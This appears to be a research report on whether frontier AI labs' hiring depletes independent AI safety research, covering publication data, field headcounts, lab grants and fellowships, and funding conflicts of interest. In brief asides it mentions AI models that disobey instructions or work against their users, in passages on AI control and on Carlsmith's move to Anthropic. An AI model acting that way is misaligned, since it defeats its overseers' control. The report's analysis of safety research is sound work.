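Researchers who left universities had averaged 2.1 papers a year, and a 65% fall would leave them with about 0.7. Their patents rose more than sixfold, but only from about 0.06 a year to 0.4.

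The two groups' output followed similar trends before they moved, so the fall doesn't look like a continuation of an earlier decline. But someone who is tired of writing papers may be more likely to choose a company than another university, and would have published less anyway. This could explain some of the 65%, though probably not most of it.

Miserocchi and colleagues used a different comparison group, people who took tenure-track posts, and found a similar result. Five years after joining a top firm, researchers published 57% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in the same way as the new professors'. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. The absolute numbers are small because the study counts only papers at the 89 conferences. Output fell from roughly one paper every two years to one every five.

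The two groups were less alike in this comparison, because people heading for top firms were already publishing more than future professors and their output was rising faster. New professors also take on students, whose papers often carry the professor's name, so part of the later gap may come from professors publishing more.

From these estimates, Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record, along with 1,978 in other areas of computer science. They warn that the figures are too high if researchers wrote extra papers to attract a job offer, and too low if their output would have kept rising had they stayed. The figures may also be too high because universities have a limited number of tenure-track posts, and someone else may now hold the post that the departing researcher would have taken. That person's papers would offset part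 of the loss.

In a given year, researchers who joined top firms became about 11 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others went on to cite, from a baseline of 26%, but their chance of publishing a highly cited AI paper rose from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Jurowetzki and colleagues compared researchers who left universities with similar researchers who stayed, and found that those who left initially rose about 8 percentile points in yearly citation rank. This advantage then shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would take about ten years to disappear.

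Companies may be releasing their most impressive results and withholding the rest. That would do little harm to a researcher's reputation, but it would make the work harder to scrutinize, because critics also need to know about the tests that went badly.

It is less clear how much of this applies to safety research. The category in Miserocchi and colleagues' data closest to scrutiny of AI systems combines computer security and the study of how people use computers with less relevant subjects, such as computational biology. Output in this category fell by about 87%, more than in any other, but from only 0.04 papers a year. They argue that when researchers in security, robotics and software testing stop publishing, fewer independent people can check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. That seems plausible, but many papers in these fields never examine a company's product, so a drop in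 publications would not reduce scrutiny by the same amount.

Conference papers are also an incomplete measure of safety research. Researchers inside and outside labs publish much of it on websites and forums, which these studies would miss. A safety researcher could join a lab, stop submitting to conferences and still publish regularly on the company's site. Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules from about 2022, after nearly all of the moves in these records, so people who join today may publish even less than the estimates suggest.

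### The next generation of professors

A smaller share of computer science PhDs now become professors soon after graduating. Miserocchi and colleagues found that 26% of 2005 graduates held tenure-track posts three years later, and 5% worked at one of the six top firms. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. The change was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 leading departments, so weaker candidates turning to industry don't explain it. Because the number of graduates has grown, universities may still be appointing as many new professors as before.

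Gofman and Jin's study found that students founded fewer AI start-ups after their professors left, but it covers only the departures of people who were already teaching. The payroll records suggest that established professors leave fairly rarely, since only about 1% of university AI researchers aged 40 or over move each year. The larger loss may be of people who would have become teachers but joined a company first. A study of departing professors does not measure that loss, because these people never taught.

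### Professors at AI companies in 2026

Press reports extend the record to 2026 but are much less precise. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies. The payroll figures suggest a larger number. If 3.4% of the 12,000 university AI researchers in the United States left in a year, that would be about 400 people. Most of them would be young researchers, however, and professors take much longer to replace. The Atlantic also counted people from many subjects besides AI, so only some of the moves, such as Anca Dragan's from Berkeley to Google DeepMind, could have reduced safety research outside the companies.

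"Current and former" professors can include people on leave as well as people who have resigned. Akcigit and colleagues would count a professor on leave as working in industry once the company became their main source of pay, but would include them in the comparison of published work only if the move lasted four years. In their records, about 70% of leavers stayed in industry over five years. This fits the prediction by Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley that most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs will not return. Until those colleagues resign, they may still hold posts that their universities can't offer to anyone else.

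## Headcounts of the AI safety field since 2020

The payroll and publication records don't separate safety researchers from other AI researchers, but several people have tried to count safety researchers directly, mostly from websites and online profiles. By their counts, the field has grown several times over since 2020, and most safety researchers work outside the frontier labs. The share who work at the labs is much less certain, and nobody has a reliable figure for how it has changed.

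### How the field is counted

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that updates one from 2022. It counts 70 organisations that do technical safety research, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, of which 67 were still active. It also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation, counting part-time work as a fraction of an FTE. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, but the author describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

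A second list covers non-technical work, which includes governance research, policy and advocacy. Rounded, the totals are:

| FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The 2022 technical total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees who did not belong to any listed organisation. The 2025 count has no such category, so technical research probably grew faster than the table suggests.

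Non-technical work probably grew more slowly than the counts indicate, because the 2025 list is more generous. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where the earlier count had about 4. A researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a public body, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Few of them would otherwise be testing models or writing papers, so the technical list is a better guide to the research that lab hiring could deplete.

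Earlier estimates are rougher. Vox put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020. For 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. The 2025 count of technical researchers is twelve times Vox's figure, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of people.

The 2025 count is probably too low for universities. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, said it had about 18 technical FTEs, but the post lists 10. The researcher also pointed out that many academics work on safety without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation, and that several Chinese groups were missing. The author agreed that the post really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations.

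### The labs' share

The technical list gives Google DeepMind 30 FTEs, OpenAI 15, Anthropic 40 and Meta 5. That makes 90 of the 604 at active organisations, or 15%. We can sort the others by employer from their names:

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, other companies, training programmes and individuals | 333 | 55% |

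The last row includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, where much of the work is training or hosting researchers. Leaving them out raises the labs' share only to 16%.

Mistakes in the lab figures matter more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates these figures partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and aims to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety. One commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author conceded that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic could be too low, since both companies had grown quickly and many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

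Another commenter noticed that the new post had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low. The author thought the longer list and a change in method explained some of the revisions. An undercount would change the labs' 15% share only if it missed different proportions of people inside and outside the labs.

If the outside figure of 514 is right and the labs have *k* times the 90 safety researchers the post lists, the labs' share of the field is 90*k* / (90*k* + 514). That share is 34% when *k* = 3, and the labs would need nearly six times the listed number to employ half the field.

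Some evidence supports a figure as high as three. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. After the labs declined to give the columnist, Parmy Olson, staff numbers, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, three times as many as the forum post gave it.

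Glass.ai used a much wider definition than the post. It included people who keep AI systems secure or try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants (outsiders paid to report flaws). Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic argued that safety work was part of all its key teams, which may be true but cannot be checked without a definition and a number.

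These figures give a wide range for the labs' share:

| Assumption | Labs | Outside | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as the forum post lists them | 90 | 514 | 15% |
| Labs three times larger, outside twice as large | 270 | 1,028 | 21% |
| Labs three times larger, outside as listed | 270 | 514 | 34% |
| Glass.ai's count for labs, outside as listed | 373 | 514 | 42% |

The 42% in the last row is probably too high. Glass.ai's definition would also include many university researchers who study computer security or the effects of chatbots, most of whom are missing from the 514. For technical research on the risks of advanced AI, a lab share of 15% to 35% seems more plausible. We can't rule out a higher figure while the labs keep their own numbers private.

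Scrutiny of frontier models depends more on how many people test them than on the size of the whole safety field. The forum post lists 50 technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, for a total of 100. It lists all three organizations as founded in 2023. By the post's count, these evaluators now have slightly more people than the four labs' safety teams, but by Glass.ai's count the labs have nearly four times as many. Half of the evaluators' staff work for the UK government's institute, so a cut to its budget could shrink this group more than several years of lab hiring.

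The outside field may also have grown more slowly than the companies it studies. A commenter on the post cited figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. The post's estimate of annual growth in technical safety research was 21%. Outside researchers could therefore be growing in number and still find it harder to keep up with what the labs produce, even if the labs had hired none of them.

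### Why the trend in the share is unknown

The forum post is not a reliable source for the labs' share in 2020, although its graphs run from 2010 to 2025. Its author had no past headcounts for most organisations and assigned each one its 2025 size for every year since it was founded. The graphs therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

By this method, the field had 154 technical FTEs in 2020, three times Vox's figure, and 45 of them (29%) were at OpenAI and DeepMind. The labs' share would then have fallen to 15% in five years, but that fall depends entirely on the assumption that OpenAI and DeepMind had as many safety researchers in 2020 as in 2025, so it isn't strong evidence against depletion. If they had 10 between them in 2020 and the figures for other organizations were right, the labs' share was 8% that year and has nearly doubled since.

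A commenter who had been in the field in 2015 said that the estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high and should be 30 at most, and the author acknowledged the problem. The 2022 post had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, which is more realistic for most groups but still an assumption. Inflated early figures also distort the 21% annual growth rate, because they make later growth look slower. A rise from 300 to 600 in three years would be 26% a year.

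Comparing the two posts' figures for the same labs avoids the backdating. The 2022 post listed 10 technical researchers each at OpenAI and DeepMind, together about 7% of the field. The 2025 post listed 45 across the two labs, again about 7%. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has the largest lab team in the 2025 list, and the 2022 figures were no less of a guess.

Founding dates are more useful because they don't require past headcounts. Of the 514 outside FTEs in 2025, 425 were at groups founded in 2021 or later and 89 were at groups that already existed in 2020. Another 20 had worked at two older organisations that the post treats as closed. Outside research could have been as large in 2020 as in 2025 only if the surviving groups had been more than five times their 2025 size. The post may omit some older groups that closed, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

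We can therefore be fairly confident that the number of outside researchers has risen a great deal since 2020. But it might have risen further without lab hiring, and the total counts five members of a Harvard student group the same as five people who could lead an audit.

Counts of the labs' own teams would help, but the labs don't publish them regularly and the teams keep changing. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had about 20 people. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

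Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of very advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). After a merger like this, a count of safety staff based on team names could fall even if everyone kept doing the same work, or stay the same while people moved to other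 projects.

Publications offer another way to follow the labs, though they measure research output rather than headcount. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then classified each item as safety research or not and fitted a curve to each company's results. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

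The fall at Anthropic may be partly an error. A commenter pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not included. Another noted that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate the safety share of their research from publications. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers the safety share of its publications regardless of the size of its safety teams.

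Counting papers by outside authors too, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does, would come closer to answering the question. But AI researchers tend to publish less after joining companies, so a fall in the labs' share of papers could mean either that the labs employed fewer researchers or that they let their researchers publish less.

### Groups that closed or shrank

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three technical AI safety organisations that closed in 2024, with 25 FTEs between them. Only one of the closures looks like a loss to lab hiring.

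The NYU Alignment Research Group, which Sam Bowman led, had 5 FTEs before it closed. Bowman went to work at Anthropic. His move is a likely cause of the closure, since a university group usually can't continue long without the professor who supervises it and raises its money, but the post gives no reason. The size of the loss also depends on where the other members went. If they joined groups outside the labs, outside research lost mainly Bowman and the students he would have trained.

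Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had 10 FTEs on the list. The institute blamed its closure on problems with the university's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Labs may have recruited some of its staff, but the hiring freeze would have shrunk the institute even if they hadn't.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to advocacy rather than closing. The post lists its technical work, with 10 FTEs, as ended, and lists it again as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs from 2024. The institute's leaders had come to doubt that technical research would succeed in time and turned to warning the public and governments. Technical research lost a group, but some of its people became full-time critics of the labs' plans, which may have increased the pressure on the labs.

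Three closures among 70 organisations is suspiciously low for a young field with unstable funding. The author was looking for organisations that existed in 2025, and a small group that had failed in 2022 would have been much harder to find. The list also records only one size for each organisation, so it would miss a group that lost half its staff to a lab but stayed open. We would need old team pages to find these losses, and some way to learn where each person went.

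### Where research fellows went

Many people enter the field through research fellowships, so fellowship alumni show where new researchers go. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits.

When a commenter asked how many fellows had gone to frontier labs, Clay said about 4.5%, or around 30 people. This excludes anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team, so it is a rough estimate of how many fellows the labs hired for other work, not of how many joined labs in total.

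We can still put an upper limit on the number who joined lab safety teams. If 80% of the 647 alumni work in AI safety, about 518 people do. More than half of them are at nonprofits, which leaves fewer than 259 for lab safety teams, universities, governments and other companies combined. Lab safety teams employ less than 40% of the alumni, and probably much less. Even counting the 30 in other lab jobs, more alumni work for nonprofits than for frontier labs.

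Clay warned that the figures were only indicative. He extracted the data quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged for himself who counted as working in AI safety. His sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, roughly half of the 446 fellows MATS says it has trained. People who left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship, which would make the 80% too high.

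An earlier survey reached 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes in 2024. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person was working to make AI more capable. The 49% could include lab employees, so this survey doesn't show the labs' share either, but the independent researchers were outside the labs when they answered.

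MATS also reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. According to the forum post, these three have 29 technical FTEs, nearly six times as many as Bowman's group had before it closed. MATS uses these successes to attract applicants, and some of the founders might have started their organisations anyway. But Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

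In Clay's data, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought inefficient. The figure was 20% for ERA alumni and 7% for MATS alumni. A second fellowship may be part of a longer training period, as one commenter argued, but it could also mean that there are too few jobs.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected 2,000–2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. Even if the field is really twice as large as that count, labs and outside groups together could not employ most of these people without growing very quickly.

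## People and money that flow from labs to outside groups

Some outside researchers who study frontier models used to work at the companies that build them, and those companies and their employees fund part of this research. Headcounts don't show this movement of people and money because they record only where people work now.

### Former lab employees who started their own groups

Beth Barnes founded METR and still runs it. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress, and at OpenAI she helped set safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. METR now does similar work from outside the labs. It estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which METR's *Why donate?* reports has doubled about every seven months for six years. It also ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source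 programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Earlier, METR drafted a prototype of the policies that tie a company's safeguards to its models' measured capabilities, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 technical FTEs at METR, about twice as many as on OpenAI's safety teams. Many of those people would have worked on safety elsewhere if METR had not existed, so we can't credit Barnes with all 31. But a lab employee who leaves to start an organisation can offset several people who join labs, because the new organisation gives others a place to work outside the labs.

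Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that was founded in October 2024, according to Wikiwand. It has produced two large forecasting projects, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and maintains an interactive model of how AI might develop. This work may help governments and the public prepare, but it doesn't involve testing a company's models, so it would not replace an evaluator whom a lab had hired.

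Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported the launch of Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. AVERI wants outside auditors to check every frontier lab and develops standards for those audits. Its paper, which has more than 30 co-authors, describes four levels of audit. The lowest resembles the limited testing that labs already commission, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty.

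Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*, but AVERI doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm, so other organizations will have to employ most of the auditors. Kahn notes that the few people with the right skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage proposes building teams of people from several professions, such as accountants, cybersecurity testers, safety researchers and academics. If that works, an audit would depend less on the rare person who can do everything, and losing one team member to a lab would matter less.

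Some people have moved in both directions between labs and outside groups. Paul Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

A lab can lose many safety researchers without outside research gaining any. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is one former employee's count and depends on whom he included, but the lower figure is close to the 15 FTEs that the forum post lists for OpenAI in 2025.

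Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic in May 2024. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes Leike's new role as almost identical to his old one. His move gave Anthropic a leading safety researcher but didn't change the number of people outside the labs. Kokotajlo did move outside the labs, as did Brundage two months after Goldman's article. Goldman does not say where the other nine went, so her list doesn't show what share of the leavers joined another lab.

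Even if all 14 or so had joined outside groups, they would have added less than 3% to the 514 outside researchers in the 2025 count. They might still have made a large difference to outside scrutiny of the labs, since few outsiders know from experience how a frontier lab works.

### Grants from the labs

The labs have paid for some outside safety research since at least 2023. Late that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund totals over $10 million and supports independent evaluations and other safety research. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

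OpenAI's nonprofit arm gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The total included $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute, presumably the same one, and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI itself has made larger grants since.

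| Date | Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Four companies and several philanthropies | Over $10 million | AI Safety Fund |
| 2024 | OpenAI's nonprofit | $950,000 | Research at Berkeley |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | The Alignment Project |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $2 million | Research on AI and children's safety |

These sums total about $20 million, including the philanthropies' share of the first. Coefficient Giving alone has given about ten times as much since January 2024. The labs' true total is higher, because the table leaves out fellowships, free use of models and smaller grants. It also leaves out OpenAI's awards to 14 policy projects in August 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these awards as a way to promote economic opportunity and help society adapt to AI.

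The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund alignment research around the world. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* dates OpenAI's contribution to 19 February. The contribution was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund of more than £27 million. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's share could pay for between five and 112 of them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money does not influence how the institute selects projects.

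Researchers funded by OpenAI's child-safety grant keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. These terms protect the results of the current grant, but researchers who want another one may still worry about how OpenAI will receive their findings.

### Fellowships

Labs also pay people to do safety research for a few months without hiring them. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and can work at Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems,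 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

OpenAI's safety fellowship lasts just under five months, so a hypothetical cohort of 20 would supply about eight researcher-years. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two internal safety teams. The timing may be a coincidence, but temporary fellows without internal access can't do everything a permanent internal team could.

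Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares OpenAI's fellowship with other labs' programmes. Anthropic also provides funding, mentoring and compute, and its fellows usually publish their research. Google and DeepMind place students on their own research teams for several months, which is closer to a temporary job at a lab than to support for outside research.

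### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could soon give far more than any of these programmes. It received about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. A tax filing put the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It had started that year with about $14 million.

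Little of this wealth had reached safety researchers by then. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, but Observer reports that $40.5 million of that went to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations. In October 2026 the Foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) presents this funding as a way to help communities use and shape AI. The grants may be worthwhile, but they add no outside safety researchers.

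The OpenAI Foundation's larger pledges are harder to interpret. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion that year across all its programmes. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief Chinese report from 4 December, says the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The report is second-hand and does not break the figure down by subject.

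In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote by June 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the model safety grants are mainly for the kind of research that labs recruit from, and their share of the total is unknown. In August, the Foundation was still advertising for the model safety programme's first grantmaker, in *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. According to the advertisement, the programme will fund independent testing, industry standards and research on how to interpret and control models.

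AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of how far the Foundation's money could go. AVERI wants to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including all other costs. At that rate, employing the 514 outside researchers in the 2025 count would cost about $240 million a year, or 0.14% of the Foundation's holdings. The Foundation could easily become the largest funder of outside safety research without reducing anyone else's grants.

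The Foundation's wealth also creates a conflict of interest. Almost all its assets are OpenAI equity, so an evaluation it funds could make it poorer by damaging confidence in the company. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation and OpenAI. Grantees might never be pressured, but they would still know which findings the Foundation had reason to dislike.

### More researchers, or more dependent ones

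A lab's grant increases the supply of outside researchers if nobody else would have paid for the research. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is a likely example. OpenAI says that experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and that its grant allowed more of them to go ahead. Some applicants might have found another funder, but many academics who could contribute to alignment research have other subjects to work on, and a game theorist without a grant, for example, would probably have continued to work on game theory.

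The same grant does much less to support scrutiny of labs. The Alignment Project funds work in subjects such as cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science, and OpenAI says it wants to encourage exploratory, conceptual research. A mathematician with one of these grants may have little occasion to criticise OpenAI. Dependence on the company then matters less, but there is also less reason to claim that the grant helps replace the critics whom labs have hired.

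Paying for tests of the funder's own models is riskier. Suppose a nonprofit employs ten evaluators, and a lab's grant pays for four of them. If the nonprofit publishes a damaging report and the lab doesn't renew, it must dismiss four people or find new money quickly. The nonprofit therefore has a reason to soften the report even if the lab never asks it to. Without the grant it would have had six evaluators with less to fear. Whether the public is better off with ten or six depends on how much the larger group holds back, which nobody has measured for AI safety. (Research on corporate funding in other fields gives some reason for concern.)

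Grant terms can reduce the risk. If a government institute chooses the projects, as in the Alignment Project, the company has no direct way to punish a researcher. A large enough grant paid in advance would also help, since the recipient could work for several years before needing the company's approval again.

### Refusing the labs' money

METR avoids the problem by taking no funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from large technology companies, AI developers and governments. It relies heavily on Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor "by far".

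Donations from lab employees are harder to judge. AVERI has accepted gifts from current and former employees of frontier labs, as long as they were not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors would love to see more accountability. He doesn't say how much they gave, but he says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. Employees who donate some of their shares and keep the rest still benefit if the lab's valuation rises, but they may also know better than most donors which problems deserve attention.

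METR turns down any donation that a frontier lab employee makes or directs. This rule is stricter than AVERI's, which suits METR's work of publishing judgements on particular companies' models. AVERI is mainly trying to establish how audits should work, so a gift from one lab's employee gives it less reason to favour that lab than METR would have. AVERI could still have reason to favour audits that all the labs would find easy to pass.

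Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, accepts paid work from the labs. Its *Our funding* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024, but not the sums involved. The work includes model evaluations and the development of a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. Epoch says that before accepting work it considers whether it will have full editorial independence, and that it will disclose sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It also holds some AI and semiconductor shares, which some evaluators would regard as a conflict of interest.

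FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, protects a narrower freedom. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it will not sign anything that would restrict its comments on models available to the public, but it may sign confidentiality agreements when it tests models before release, and often can't discuss the results. It can therefore criticize a lab publicly while working for it, but may have to withhold its most useful findings.

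### Whether outside groups can afford to refuse

METR's finances suggest that a prominent evaluator can manage without the labs' money, but METR's work is expensive. Barnes says the labs' arguments about safety are becoming more complex, so METR needs people who understand the latest research and might otherwise work at a lab. It has to compete with the labs directly for these people, so the more the labs pay, the more it must raise from donors to stay independent.

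AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched. It plans to spend $464,000 per person, including rent, equipment and all other expenses, which is less than the $517,300 that AI researchers at the 90th percentile earned in industry in 2021. AVERI probably can't match a lab's best offers, but it can hire people who care about the work enough to accept less.

Smaller groups may have fewer choices. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one fund and one individual donor. Epoch is much larger, but Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million since June 2022, roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives a figure. Nearly half came in one grant in October 2026. These donors don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than a lab to suppress an unwelcome finding. But a group that refuses the labs' money and then loses its main donor could close, and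 its researchers might well take jobs at the labs.

None of the evaluators is fully independent of the companies' goodwill. METR makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which labs charge for their models, and five companies have offered AVERI free credits. If the companies withdrew these benefits, donors could pay for the use of public models, but they could not buy access to unreleased ones, which METR needs for much of its work on the labs' internal risks.

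## What researchers and hiring managers say about joining labs or staying out

Outside groups that refuse the labs' money also have to recruit people who will turn down lab jobs. Several researchers have written about deciding whether to join a lab. Their accounts are good evidence of what they say they want from an employer, but weak evidence about everyone else. Few people publish an essay about a job offer, and those who do have usually already decided and want to defend their decision. They may also understate how much pay mattered to them, because it sounds like a worse reason than preventing a catastrophe.

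### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith gives the most detailed account. He joined Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 he left to help write Claude's constitution, or model spec, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have.

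He thinks this document could matter a great deal as models become more capable than people, and that his background suits him to the work. He also raises the objection that the greatest danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable model obeys even an instruction as easy to write as "do not take over the world".

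Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but has several replies. A model could cause a disaster by following a badly chosen instruction too literally. Many cases will fall somewhere between obedience and open disobedience. The content of the instructions may affect how well a company can train a model to follow them, and it also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

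His other main reason was to learn how a frontier lab works. He had been writing essays about how to solve the alignment problem, and he wanted to work with people who might put such ideas into practice so that he could find out what he had missed.

He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The company can do alignment research on frontier models and publish it, show the public how models misbehave, and argue for regulation. But it also adds to the race between labs and may bring dangerous systems closer. He doesn't think this settles his own decision, because a safety researcher might do good even at a company that does harm overall.

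Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks technology like the company's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

He also concedes much of the depletion argument. He writes that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company and leave the field too dependent on one organisation. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on these risks, though he also thinks he can do this particular work better at Anthropic and sees advantages in having many colleagues who share his concerns.

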